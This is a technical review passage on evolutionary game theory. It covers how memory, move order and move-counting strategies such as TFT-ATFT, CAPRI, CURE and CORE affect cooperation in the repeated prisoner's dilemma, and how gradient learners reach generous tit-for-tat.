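A reactive player who defects by accident has no record of it. When the co-player retaliates, the reactive player sees only a defection and defects in return. A player who remembers its own moves can treat the retaliation as a response to its mistake and not retaliate.

Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, found a partner strategy with two rounds of memory that never earns less than its opponent. They tested all 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies against three requirements. A strategy had to return to full cooperation with a copy of itself as errors became rare, prevent any co-player from exploiting it repeatedly, and earn more than an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) when playing against one. The four strategies that passed differed only in their moves after both players made a mistake at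 the same time, and only one recovered from that as well.

The researchers named it TFT-ATFT. It normally plays TFT. After its own mistake it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the co-player's last move. It goes back to TFT once both players have cooperated again, or if the co-player defects twice in a row while the player is cooperating. If one of two such players defects by accident in round 1, play continues like this:

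| Round | Player who made the mistake | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, by accident | C |
| 2 | D, the opposite of C | D, copying D |
| 3 | C, the opposite of D | D, copying D |
| 4 | C, the opposite of D | C, copying C |
| 5 | C, back to TFT | C |

The player must defect a second time, in round 2. If it returned to cooperation at once, the other player would retaliate in the same round, and the two would start taking turns defecting. Defecting again brings both of them to mutual defection, and from there the player can cooperate first. Each player earns 0.5 over the first three rounds, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation, so neither earns more than the other.

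The player detects its own mistake by comparing its last move with the move TFT required, which was the co-player's move one round earlier. Only the player's own mistake starts the recovery sequence, so a co-player cannot trigger it. A hostile co-player can exploit the two cooperative moves in rounds 3 and 4, but the player then returns to TFT and cannot be exploited this way again until its next mistake.

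Any strategy that meets the first two requirements is a partner whatever the values of b and c, at least in the limit of rare errors. If a co-player could earn more than R against it, the player would have to earn at least as much, and together they would earn more than 2R, which is impossible. A friendly rival therefore doesn't need to adjust its forgiveness to c/b, as an ordinary partner does.

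TFT-ATFT is less friendly towards unconditional cooperators (ALLC). After one accidental defection against ALLC, it keeps defecting, because it then does the opposite of its co-player, which keeps cooperating. Yi and colleagues wanted this property because ALLC can spread by chance in a population of TFT players, where it does just as well as TFT, and defectors can then exploit it. They tested TFT-ATFT in a large population, starting from 4,854 different mixtures of it and the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and a 1 per cent error rate. TFT-ATFT took over almost completely from 99.3 per cent of the starting points. However, it had a longer memory than any competitor, and the calculation assumes games much longer than the average gap between errors.

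### A faster recovery with three rounds

Strategies that remember three rounds instead of two can recover with half as many defections. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to list every friendly rival among the deterministic memory-3 strategies. They found about seven trillion, or roughly one in every 2.6 million strategies. With two rounds of memory there are only eight, including the four that passed all three of the earlier tests.

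One of these strategies, named CAPRI, can be described in five rules. The player cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts punishment for its own mistake, punishes the co-player's mistake with one defection, recovers cooperation if either player cooperates after a run of mutual defection, and in all other cases defects. When one of two CAPRI players defects by accident, the other defects once in the next round while the first cooperates, and then both cooperate again. The player who made the mistake plays CDCC and the other plays CCDC. Each earns a total of 0.5 over the two disturbed rounds instead of 1.

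No rival could recover faster, because a rival has to answer an unprovoked defection at least once. A player that recovered the same way with only two rounds of memory could be exploited. A co-player could repeat DCDC and be punished for only one of the two defections. After the second defection, the player's last two moves are DC and the co-player's are CD. The player would remember the same moves if it had just defected by mistake and been punished, so it would cooperate. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the co-player would average 0.5 and the player 0.125. Remembering a third round lets the player tell the two situations apart. CAPRI therefore uses the order of both its own moves and the co-player's.

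CAPRI does well in an evolving population once someone supplies it, but a random search would rarely find it. In their 2020 simulations, Murase and Baek introduced new strategies one at a time into a population of imitators. Most were reactive-1 strategies, and one in a hundred was CAPRI. CAPRI dominated across almost the whole range of benefits, population sizes and error rates.

Their later simulations drew new strategies from the whole memory-3 space. In a population where everyone could meet everyone else, friendly rivals made up only about one in a thousand of the strategies in use. That is far more than chance would produce, but too few to affect cooperation much. Large populations with a high benefit mostly settled on other cooperative strategies, while small populations or low benefits favoured rivals that didn't cooperate.

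Friendly rivals did take over when Murase and Baek divided the population into a thousand groups of two. Players met only the other member of their group but sometimes copied someone from another group. A strategy must earn at least as much as its opponent to hold its place within a pair, and it must earn well against itself to spread to other pairs. Friendly rivals do both, and cooperation came close to 100 per cent even at benefits too low to support it in the undivided population. But when new strategies appeared rarely compared with copying between groups, other cooperative strategies gradually displaced the friendly rivals.

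### Keeping a running balance

TFT-ATFT and CAPRI depend on the order of moves, but a player who counts both sides' defections doesn't need to know the order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) propose such a strategy, CURE, in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*. A CURE player keeps a running balance of its co-player's defections minus its own, and cooperates as long as the balance is no higher than a fixed tolerance, Δ.

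With Δ = 0, two CURE players recover from a mistake the same way CAPRI players do. The player who suffered the defection now has a balance of 1 and defects once, which brings it back to 0. Meanwhile the other player has a balance of −1 and keeps cooperating. With Δ = 1, the co-player does not punish the first mistake, but it still counts toward the balance. If the same player makes another mistake before the balance has changed, the co-player retaliates once.

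CURE's next move depends only on the two totals, so the order of the defections does not matter. Unlike the usual counting strategies, it counts the player's own moves too and includes every round. It is also easier to update than a count over the last n rounds, because the player needs only the old balance and the latest round.

The rule forces equal payoffs at any error rate. If the co-player keeps defecting, the CURE player eventually intends to defect every time, and from then on only accidents change the balance. Accidents raise it as often as they lower it, so the balance grows much more slowly than the number of rounds and the two players' average rates of defection converge. Unlike a memory-n strategy, CURE returns ever more rarely to histories after which it would cooperate with a defector, as the balance moves further from the threshold. The payoffs are exactly equal only if the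 balance can grow without limit.

Two CURE players with a tolerance of 1 cooperate in 98.7 per cent of rounds when the error rate is 1 per cent, according to Li and colleagues' formula. The highest possible rate is 99 per cent, and two reactive rivals could not exceed 50 per cent. Even with an error rate of 10 per cent, CURE players cooperate in 87 per cent of rounds.

Without errors, CURE is both a partner and a rival. With errors, it remains an exact rival but is no longer quite a best reply to itself. Always cooperating (ALLC) does slightly better against CURE, because an ALLC player never defects to punish an accident. With b = 1, c = 0.5, a 1 per cent error rate and a tolerance of 1, switching from CURE to ALLC raises a player's payoff from about 0.493 to 0.495. The gain disappears as errors become rare, but it lets ALLC players invade a CURE population, and CURE does not exploit them,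 whereas TFT-ATFT does.

Li and colleagues also let CURE compete with 14,641 memory-1 strategies in a large simulated population. With Axelrod's payoffs, most of the population ended up using CURE. When they raised R from 3 to about 3.7, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) took over.

To see whether people behave this way, they recruited 172 participants online and paired them for at least 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the pairs, each decision had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by the computer. Participants knew when their own decision had been reversed but not when the other person's had. They cooperated in 62.7 per cent of rounds with errors and 73.3 per cent without. The researchers compared each person's decisions with the predictions of eight strategies, including TFT, WSLS, TFT-ATFT, CAPRI and CURE with a tolerance of 3. Without errors, all eight predicted decisions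 equally well. With errors, only CURE correctly predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial number of people.

This is weaker evidence for mental bookkeeping than it first appears, because before each decision the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far, which is the information CURE uses. The eight strategies also didn't include ALLC, and someone who meant to cooperate every time would match CURE perfectly unless the other person got more than three defections ahead. The experiment shows that people forgive more than the short-memory strategies allow, but not that they do it by tracking the balance of defections.

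### Counting matches instead of defections

*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more recent strategy, coordinated reciprocity (CORE), which uses a different tally. The player tracks how consistently the two players make the same move, using an index that starts at 0, rises by 1 after each match, and falls by 1 after a mismatch. The player cooperates only when the index is at its maximum, θ*, and a mismatch at that point resets it to 0. CORE is therefore order-sensitive, because a mismatch lowers the index more at the maximum than below it.

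When one of two CORE players defects by accident, both indexes drop to 0. Both players then defect for θ* rounds, which counts as matching, and return to cooperation. With θ* = 3, one mistake leads to six further defections, compared with three for TFT-ATFT and one for CAPRI.

CORE grew out of simpler strategies that cooperate only after K matching rounds in a row. In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) derived how often two players using such a strategy cooperate. With a 1 per cent error rate, their formula gives a cooperation rate of 93 per cent for K = 3 but only 85 per cent for K = 8, because another mistake during recovery restarts the count. In CORE, the same mistake usually removes only one point, so two players recover more reliably.

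Zhang and colleagues prove that CORE is an equilibrium if θ* is at least c/(b − c). This threshold can be derived from a match against ALLD. Both players defect until the index reaches θ*, then the CORE player cooperates once and the index returns to 0. The defector therefore earns b once every θ* + 1 rounds, an average of b/(θ* + 1) per round, which is no more than b − c exactly when the condition holds. With θ* = 1, the index records only whether the players' last moves matched, so CORE cooperates whenever WSLS would, and the condition becomes the familiar b ≥ 2c.

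The same match shows that CORE is not a rival. With θ* = 3, b = 1 and c = 0.5, ALLD averages 0.25 a round and the CORE player averages −0.125. A higher threshold makes the loss smaller but never removes it.

CORE doesn't meet the definition of a partner used here, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as one. It opens with defection and never settles into cooperation with a player who always cooperates. Each round in which CORE defects and the co-player cooperates is a mismatch, so the index stays at 0, and cooperation starts only if the co-player defects first. This harshness was an advantage in the researchers' simulations. CURE did slightly better than CORE when only those two strategies competed, but when ALLC was also available, it spread among the CURE players, and CORE then exploited the ALLC players and took over the population.

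## Populations that copy success: order of moves against counts

Researchers found TFT-ATFT and CAPRI by searching through lists of strategies, and designed CURE and CORE by hand. A population that learns by copying successful members has to come across good strategies by chance, and each one lasts only until another displaces it. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated such populations, letting some use any reactive strategy and limiting others to strategies that count moves but ignore their order. Their simulations are the most direct test so far of whether order matters.

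### How a new strategy takes over

Each population has 100 members, who all start by always defecting (ALLD). In every step, one member tries a new strategy, a mutant, whose probabilities of cooperating are independent random draws between 0 and 1. Members then copy each other, favouring strategies with higher payoffs, until either everyone uses the mutant strategy or nobody does. Only then does the next mutant appear. This method comes from Imhof and Nowak. It assumes that mutations are rare, and it is fast because a formula gives the probability that a mutant takes over:

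φ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ exp[−β(π_M(j) − π_R(j))])

The sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1, and the product over j from 1 to i. N is the population size, and π_M(j) and π_R(j) are the payoffs of the mutant and resident strategies when j members use the mutant strategy. β, the strength of selection, sets how much payoffs matter. If the two strategies always earn the same, φ is 1/N, or 1 per cent here.

The main simulations used b = 1, c = 0.5 and β = 1. They ran for 10 million steps with one or two rounds of memory and 20 million with three.

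With these settings, a single defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) about 40 per cent of the time. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) has about a one in ten million chance of replacing a population of unconditional defectors (ALLD), because it earns less than ALLD however many members have adopted it. A stricter strategy, which cooperates 99 per cent of the time after a cooperation and 10 per cent after a defection, out-earns ALLD once 14 members use it and takes over about 2 per cent of the time. More forgiving strategies can then replace it, so populations of defectors usually adopt a stricter strategy before a generous one.

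### Partners evolve, and order helps

Glynatsi and colleagues ran 20 simulations for each set of strategies and recorded the strategy that resisted the most mutants in each simulation. All the recorded strategies behaved like partners. They kept cooperating with a co-player who had cooperated in every remembered round, and after defections they cooperated less often, within the limits for partners.

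Random draws practically never produce a perfectly nice strategy, so the researchers counted a strategy as a partner if it cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time after full cooperation and met all the other conditions. The share of partners and the overall level of cooperation rose and fell together as the researchers varied the cost of cooperation, the strength of selection and the length of memory. Cooperation was high only where partners evolved. A population of unconditional cooperators would also cooperate, but such populations evidently don't last.

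Longer memory led to more cooperation, mainly when players could use the order of moves. In the preprint, Glynatsi and colleagues called the effect of longer memory negligible for strategies that only count moves, and so claimed that order was necessary. In the published version, they wrote that counting "considerably dampened" any positive effect. The later wording fits the evidence better. In simulations of players who remember both their own moves and the co-player's, longer memory increased cooperation even when players only counted, though by less than when they could use the order.

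### Why evolved strategies punish at once

The reactive-2 strategies that evolved tended to defect more often after CD, when the co-player had just defected, than after DC, when the co-player had defected a round earlier. This was unexpected because the partner conditions limit only the average of p(CD) and p(DC), so a partner could equally well do the opposite.

The equilibrium conditions treat CD and DC alike because a player who switches from cooperation to defection must switch back before doing so again. In a long game, the two sequences therefore occur equally often in any co-player's moves. Timing can matter only if the co-player responds to it. Two perfect partners never defect against each other, so they have nothing to respond to, but two players who cooperate 99 per cent of the time after CC occasionally defect. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, such near-partners resist mutants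 better if they punish immediately.

A counting player cannot do this. Using order therefore brings a real strategic advantage, though it appears only when cooperation is slightly unreliable.

### How easily chance produces a partner

Another possible reason for the difference lies in the way the simulations generate strategies. With random mutants, the outcome can depend on the shares of the strategy space that partners and stable defectors occupy. A stable defector must not reward occasional cooperation too well. If a co-player cooperates in a share x of rounds, the defector may cooperate with an average probability of at most x(c/b). At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the shares are as follows:

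| Memory and strategy set | Partners, among nice strategies | Stable defectors, among strategies that keep defecting after only defections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Two rounds, order | 44% | 6.3% | 7 |
| Two rounds, counts | 38% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Three rounds, order | 36% | 0.1% | about 370 |
| Three rounds, counts | 28% | 2.8% | 10 |

Longer memory doesn't make partners more common. It makes stable defectors rarer, and this happens much faster when strategies can use order.

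This is because most of the conditions for order-sensitive strategies apply to averages of several probabilities. Averages of random numbers tend to be close to one half, which is below most of the limits for partners and above most of the limits for stable defectors. A counting strategy has only one random number for each count, which is more likely to be extreme than an average.

Much of this advantage, as measured by these shares, comes from the method of drawing mutants, and little of it from what a player gains by tracking order. Suppose the program drew a separate number for each three-round history and gave a counting player the average for all histories with the same count. The player would still only count, but the ratio of partners to stable defectors would rise from 10 to 235.

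The outcome depends on more than the shares. In simulations of games with three actions, Lesigang and colleagues found that an equilibrium's prevalence depended on how easily mutation produced it and how well it resisted invasion. Prompt punishment improves resistance, while the averaging effect makes partners easier to find. The difference in cooperation that Glynatsi and colleagues measured may reflect both effects.

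### When players also remember their own moves

Reactive partners evolved in these simulations partly because most other strategies were unavailable. When players can also use their own past moves, populations tend to settle on different ones.

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, required a strategy to keep up mutual cooperation, recover from errors within a few rounds, and answer a defection with several rounds of defection. They proved that only the all-or-none strategies meet all three requirements. These forerunners of CORE cooperate only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. With k = 1, the strategy is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS).

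If two such players remember k rounds, one defection leads to k rounds of mutual defection. The minimum benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), which is 2 for win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), therefore generalises to (k + 1)/k. With two rounds of memory, a ratio of 1.5 is enough.

The researchers then checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-2 strategies at an error rate of 1 per cent, looking for strict equilibria, in which every alternative strategy does worse. For benefits between one and ten times the cost, only 11 strategies were both cooperative and stable. Four were equivalent to the two-round all-or-none strategy, four to WSLS, and three were versions of WSLS that punish a round late. None of the 11 is reactive, because they all respond to the player's own moves as well as the co-player's. If the co-player cooperated in both of the last two rounds, they cooperate when the player also cooperated twice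 but defect when the player defected twice.

Longer memory made cooperation stable at a lower benefit but slightly less frequent. The four strategies equivalent to two-round all-or-none were stable at a benefit of about 1.53 times the cost, compared with 2.04 for those equivalent to WSLS. They cooperated with their own kind in about 95 per cent of rounds, compared with 97 per cent, because each mistake took longer to repair.

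Simulations with randomising strategies gave similar results. They used almost the same method as the 2024 study, with 100 players and 10 million mutants. Cooperation rose sharply among memory-2 players once b/c passed 1.5, whereas memory-1 players cooperated much only when it was above 2. The most abundant strategies resembled all-or-none. Memory-2 players could have used WSLS, which depends only on the last round, but the strategies that lasted longest used both remembered rounds.

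Reactive partners have a weakness that helps explain this. A player who always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1/(k + 1) withstands defectors at the same benefit-to-cost ratio as the k-round all-or-none strategy. But Hilbe and colleagues point out that unconditional cooperators can spread among such players and then allow defectors to invade. WSLS resists unconditional cooperators because a WSLS player who defects against one by mistake keeps defecting and profits.

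Hilbe and colleagues also tested strategies that depend only on how many times each player cooperated in the last one to three rounds. The most abundant strategies were still similar to the earlier ones, cooperating if both players had cooperated equally often and defecting otherwise. But remembering more rounds no longer raised cooperation substantially.

Forgetting the order of moves is a clear disadvantage here. Suppose each player cooperated once in the last two rounds. They may have cooperated together and then defected together, or they may have taken turns exploiting each other. An all-or-none player cooperates in the first case, because the players' moves matched in both rounds, and defects in the second. A player who sees only the two totals can't tell the cases apart. CORE's index shows whether the moves coincided, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues CORE outperformed memory-1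 and memory-2 strategies.

Remembering one's own moves helps only under some conditions. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), memory-1 strategies promote cooperation better than reactive-1 strategies when errors are rare and the game is likely to continue. Under other conditions, reactive strategies do better.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

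A population that has reached a partner strategy eventually loses it. Unconditional cooperators spread and let defectors invade, and cooperation doesn't return until another strict reciprocator appears. A reported cooperation rate is therefore an average over long periods of cooperation and defection.

In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) measured how long periods of cooperation and defection lasted in a demanding donation game, where the cost of cooperating is 95 per cent of the benefit. When mutations were rare, the defecting periods were long because strategies resembling tit-for-tat (TFT) seldom appeared. More frequent mutation shortened them. Among 100 players, it also shortened the cooperative periods. Among 500 or 1,000 players, more mutation, up to a point, left the cooperative periods about as long or made them longer,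 because a varied mix of strategies slowed the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5 and 5 per cent, the population cooperated nearly all the time. Players needed to remember only one round of both players' moves (a memory-1 strategy). Across the prisoner's dilemmas Nowak tested, populations of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1 per cent reached the maximum payoff with memory-1 strategies. Populations of 100 with rare mutations kept earning low payoffs in many of the same games.

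This limits what the 2024 simulations can show about memory in general. They used 100 players and rare mutations, where cooperation is fragile and longer memory can help most. Nowak also drew mutants differently, giving each probability a one-third chance of being as low as possible and a one-third chance of being as high as possible, and otherwise drawing it uniformly. About 35 per cent of mutants would then cooperate at least 95 per cent of the time after full cooperation, compared with 5 per cent under uniform draws. Nowak's simulations did not test reactive or counting strategies separately, so they do not show whether order still matters in large, varied populations.

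Longer memory helped when Nowak restricted players to nearly deterministic strategies. With one round of memory, populations were inefficient in the prisoner's dilemma, but with two rounds they reached the maximum payoff in every game.

### When simpler strategies beat complex ones

In all of these simulations, the members of a population draw on the same set of strategies. The results show which set leads to more cooperation, but a player with a larger set might still lose to one with a smaller set.

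Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, paired learners who could use memory-1 strategies, reactive-1 strategies or only unconditional ones. Their learners do not copy anyone. Now and then, one of the two considers a random new strategy from its own set and is more likely to switch the more it would gain against the current co-player. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and fairly strong selection (β = 100), the average payoffs over a billion steps were:

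| Player | Against a memory-1 learner | Against a reactive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-1 learner | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| Reactive learner | 0.142 | 0.114 |

A player earns more with the smaller, reactive set of strategies whichever kind of learner it faces, but two memory-1 learners earn more than two reactive learners. Choosing between the sets is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, which Schmid and colleagues call a memory dilemma. No pair came close to the 0.5 each that full cooperation would have earned them.

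Schmid and colleagues attributed the advantage to how the learners search. A random memory-1 strategy has four probabilities and usually cooperates at a middling rate, while a random reactive strategy has two and more often cooperates almost always or almost never. When cooperation is hard to sustain, it helps to find a strategy that defects consistently. To test this, they drew four random numbers for every learner and averaged them in pairs to make reactive strategies. The dilemma disappeared, and memory-1 learners won. When they instead used the more extreme number of each pair, the dilemma returned.

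The memory dilemma was weaker when selection was very strong and cooperating reduced a player's own payoff only slightly, and also when learners sometimes imitated their co-players. In a similar contest between order-sensitive and counting players, either type could win. Counting strategies have fewer probabilities to get right and reach extremes more easily, which could help a counting player do well against an order-sensitive one even if a population of only counting players cooperates less.

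## Gradient learners and generous tit-for-tat

Schmid and colleagues' learners jump from one random strategy to another. Gradient learners move in small steps, always in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, and don't anticipate how others will adapt. Two such learners usually end up defecting, but large populations can do better. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found that these populations reach generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) if some members learn faster than others.

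Their agents use reactive-1 strategies, so each adjusts only its probability of cooperating after its opponent cooperates, p(C), and after its opponent defects, p(D).

### When it pays to cooperate more

An agent's degree of reciprocity is r = p(C) − p(D). It is 1 for tit-for-tat (TFT), c/b for GTFT, and 0 for ALLC and ALLD, which ignore the co-player.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which a learner and its co-player cooperate. The co-player cooperates with probability p₂(D) after a defection, and its probability is higher by r₂ after a cooperation. So x₂ = p₂(D) + r₂x₁, and in the same way x₁ = p₁(D) + r₁x₂. The learner's payoff is bx₂ − cx₁, and solving the two equations gives

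π = [b(p₂(D) + r₂p₁(D)) − c(p₁(D) + r₁p₂(D))] / (1 − r₁r₂).

Now suppose the learner raises either of its probabilities slightly. For each extra cooperation it pays c, and the co-player responds with r₂ extra cooperations on average, worth br₂. Cooperating more therefore pays exactly when

r₂ > c/b.

At b = 1 and c = 0.5, each extra cooperation costs the learner 0.5 and earns it 0.7 from a co-player with p(C) = 0.9 and p(D) = 0.2. If the co-player's p(D) were 0.6, each extra cooperation would earn only 0.3. The learner's own strategy affects how much it gains or loses by changing, but not whether it should cooperate more or less.

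The same threshold separates reactive-1 partners from strategies that keep defection stable. GTFT is exactly at the threshold, so a learner that meets only GTFT players gains nothing by changing its strategy.

How much a learner changes each probability depends on how often it uses that probability. It uses p(C) only after the co-player cooperates, so the payoff gradient is proportional to x₂ for p(C) and to 1 − x₂ for p(D). When almost everyone defects, learners change p(D) quickly and p(C) hardly at all.

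### Equal and varied learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents at b = 1 and c = 0.5. Starting strategies were drawn uniformly from all possible values, and the simulation was deterministic from then on. Both probabilities were kept between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small rate of execution errors. In each step, every agent played the whole population, including itself. All the agents then updated their strategies simultaneously, each by its learning rate times the gradient of its average payoff. In one population every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

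The agents with equal rates all ended at ALLD, where they earned almost nothing. The agents with varied rates approached GTFT, with p(C) = 0.999 and p(D) = 0.499, and earned close to the 0.5 per round that full cooperation would earn.

This end point is the only cooperative equilibrium for reactive-1 players who make errors. Errors keep producing defections to forgive, so each learner gains by forgiving more as long as the other agents' degrees of reciprocity exceed c/b. As a result, p(D) rises to the highest value a partner can have, and the learners are unexploitable only in the partner sense.

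### How slow learners preserve reciprocity

Both populations begin by becoming less forgiving. Only one agent in eight starts with a degree of reciprocity above 0.5, and Wolfe and Plotkin calculated that, against the starting mixture, every strategy gains by lowering both probabilities. Fast learners lose much of their p(C) as well as their p(D). Slow learners with a high p(C) have barely changed by the time most of the others are defecting. These slow learners then lower p(D) but keep most of their p(C). Against a population of only ALLD players, p(D) falls 999 times as fast as p(C), so a learner's p(C) drops by little more than 0.001 as its p(D) falls.

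In the second stage, every agent's p(D) is at its minimum and only p(C) changes. The population with equal rates has a higher average p(C) at this point, but the population with varied rates has a higher maximum. The most reciprocal agents strongly influence each other, because each returns most of the other's cooperation and one extra cooperation can go back and forth many times. A co-player with a degree of reciprocity of 0.9 outweighs about 42 defectors for an agent like itself, but only one or two for an agent at ALLD. Strong reciprocators can therefore gain from cooperating more while defectors still do better by defecting.

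Wolfe and Plotkin tested when varied rates matter by changing the rates at the start of this stage. The population that had varied rates until then still reached GTFT when they gave all its agents the same, sufficiently low rate. The population that had equal rates until then still ended at ALLD when they varied its agents' rates. By this stage, the agents' values of p(C) largely determine the outcome.

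Next, the cooperative population moves towards GTFT. Agents near TFT start to forgive before any agent has left ALLD. As these agents cooperate more, defectors begin to gain by following them. Fast learners soon get close to GTFT, while slower ones take a longer route and become more forgiving on the way. By step 5,800, every agent has a p(C) of 0.999, and the average p(D) is 0.41.

The last stage is slow. When the average p(D) approaches 0.5, some of the most forgiving agents start to lower p(C), because others now let so many defections pass. Most of the population responds by forgiving less, and nearly all the exploiters return to full reciprocity. After 25,000 steps, one agent still had a p(C) of only 0.68. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the simulation with a representative sample of 125 agents and learning rates 100 times as high. After ten billion more updates, the sample was very close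 to GTFT but had not quite reached it.

### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem applies to the second stage, when every agent's p(D) is at its minimum. Each agent has a score of (br − c)(1 + r), where r is its degree of reciprocity. The score is positive if r is above c/b and negative if r is below it. If the average score is positive and p(D) stays at its minimum, all agents reach TFT in a finite number of steps. In a population of only TFT and ALLD players with b = 1 and c = 0.5, the average score is positive when more than a third play TFT.

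Real gradient learners would not keep p(D) at its minimum. Once everyone's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, every agent gains by forgiving more, so the population starts to forgive before it reaches TFT. This half of the theorem therefore doesn't prove that unrestricted learners reach TFT or GTFT. Wolfe and Plotkin expect populations that reach TFT under the restriction to usually reach GTFT without it, but their evidence comes from simulations.

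The other half gives a condition under which the population reaches ALLD. It holds without the restriction because an agent that gains by lowering p(C) also gains by lowering p(D), which keeps p(D) at its minimum. But the condition is very conservative, because it assumes that strong reciprocators have the greatest possible influence on any learner. With the settings used here, a single TFT player among 2,499 defectors violates it.

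Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered the second stage. The population with equal rates met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900. The one with varied rates started to forgive before it met the condition for TFT.

The second theorem assumes that every agent already has the highest possible p(C). If c/b is below 0.998, the only distribution of p(D) in which no agent gains by changing its own p(D) is the one where everyone plays GTFT. This holds for populations of any size. The theorem does not establish that learners reach this state, or that they return to it after some of them lower p(C).

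### Disturbances, noise and population size

GTFT is a fixed point because, as an equalizer, it gives no agent a reason to change. But it is not locally stable, because if all agents become slightly more forgiving, their degree of reciprocity falls below c/b and each gains by cooperating less.

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that agents who share a strategy and a learning rate never return to GTFT after such a change, provided that the rate is at most (1 − c/b)²/b, or 0.25 here. In a simulation with 250 agents, raising every p(D) by one millionth sent a population with equal rates to minimum forgiveness, and then to ALLD. A population with varied rates also moved away from GTFT after the same change, but its slow learners kept a high p(C), and the population returned to GTFT through shrinking oscillations.

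The researchers then ran 500 simulations of each kind of population, using less regular disturbances. They moved a random share of the 250 agents away from GTFT, each by up to 0.01 and in its own random direction. Every agent returned to the maximum p(C) in every run with varied rates, while none did in any run with equal rates. The proof about equal rates assumes that all agents are moved in the same way, but these simulations suggest that recovery does not depend on this.

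Noise can have the same effect as varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update, a population with equal learning rates also settled near GTFT. Larger changes had the same result but left the agents' strategies more spread out. Estimating gradients from a sample of co-players would introduce another kind of randomness, and its effect is unknown.

Even with noise, most pairs of learners who played only each other ended up defecting. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9 per cent were cooperating in fewer than 5 per cent of rounds by step 1,240, while the other 1.1 per cent stayed near full cooperation. In a large population, a few strong reciprocators can profit from playing each other while the rest defect, but a pair has no other members to keep cooperation going.

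Results were also more predictable in larger populations. With 1,000 agents, nearly all runs with the same benefit-to-cost ratio and spread of learning rates ended the same way, whereas runs with ten agents had mixed results. A wider spread allowed populations to cooperate at lower benefits, but below some benefit no spread was enough.

### Selfish learning in pairs and in populations

Pairs also do badly when learners can use their own last move. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, paired selfish learners that used memory-1 strategies, with b = 2 and c = 1, the same benefit-to-cost ratio as in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations. Each learner repeatedly tried a slightly different strategy and kept it if it earned more against the current co-player. Of 100,000 pairs with random starting strategies, about 6 per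 cent ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection. Pairs that started at ALLD never moved away from it.

Changing one learner's goal was enough to make most pairs cooperate. This learner tried to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earned similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when they didn't. Starting from mutual defection, it increasingly rewarded cooperation until its selfish co-player gained by cooperating too. This required temporary losses that a selfish gradient learner would not accept.

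Selfish learners can also escape defection if they keep changing co-players. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 gradient learners with memory-1 strategies, Axelrod's payoffs and equal learning rates. In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When each agent met a random co-player at every step, the average fell at first, then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

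With reactive-1 strategies, the population changed in much the same way as Wolfe and Plotkin's. Most agents moved towards ALLD, but some stayed near TFT and made it profitable for others to cooperate. In the end, agents nearly always returned cooperation and forgave some defections. The starting mixture matters because learners cannot find reciprocity if no agent reciprocates. If everyone starts at ALLD, changing co-players does not help.

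Wolfe and Plotkin attribute this earlier result to the brief, random encounters, but that may not be the whole explanation. McAvoy and colleagues also modelled an infinitely large population, in which only the average effect of all possible encounters matters. That population cooperated even though everyone learned at the same rate, whereas Wolfe and Plotkin's infinitely large population with equal rates defected.

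The two models also differ in other ways, including their payoffs, step sizes and starting strategies. McAvoy and colleagues mostly drew starting probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. About 4 per cent of reactive-1 strategies drawn this way are close to TFT, with p(C) above 0.9 and p(D) below 0.1, compared with 1 per cent under a uniform distribution. But their memory-1 learners also reached cooperation from uniform draws, so the starting strategies may not explain the difference either. Equal learning rates don't lead to defection in every large population.

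Extra information can hurt a gradient learner, as it did the random searchers in Schmid and colleagues' memory dilemma. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2021) paired a memory-1 learner with a reactive-1 learner. Against a co-player with a fixed strategy, the reactive learner improved faster but the memory-1 learner eventually earned more. When both learned at once, the reactive learner usually ended up exploiting the memory-1 learner. Because the memory-1 learner could take its own last move into account, it sometimes became more generous after a defection, and the reactive learner took advantage of this.

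### What happens with longer memory

Agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's model remember only one move, so the model cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of counts. It shows that gradient learners can reach a partner strategy without using order, but not whether learners who remember more moves would use the order of those moves, or cooperate more reliably if they did.

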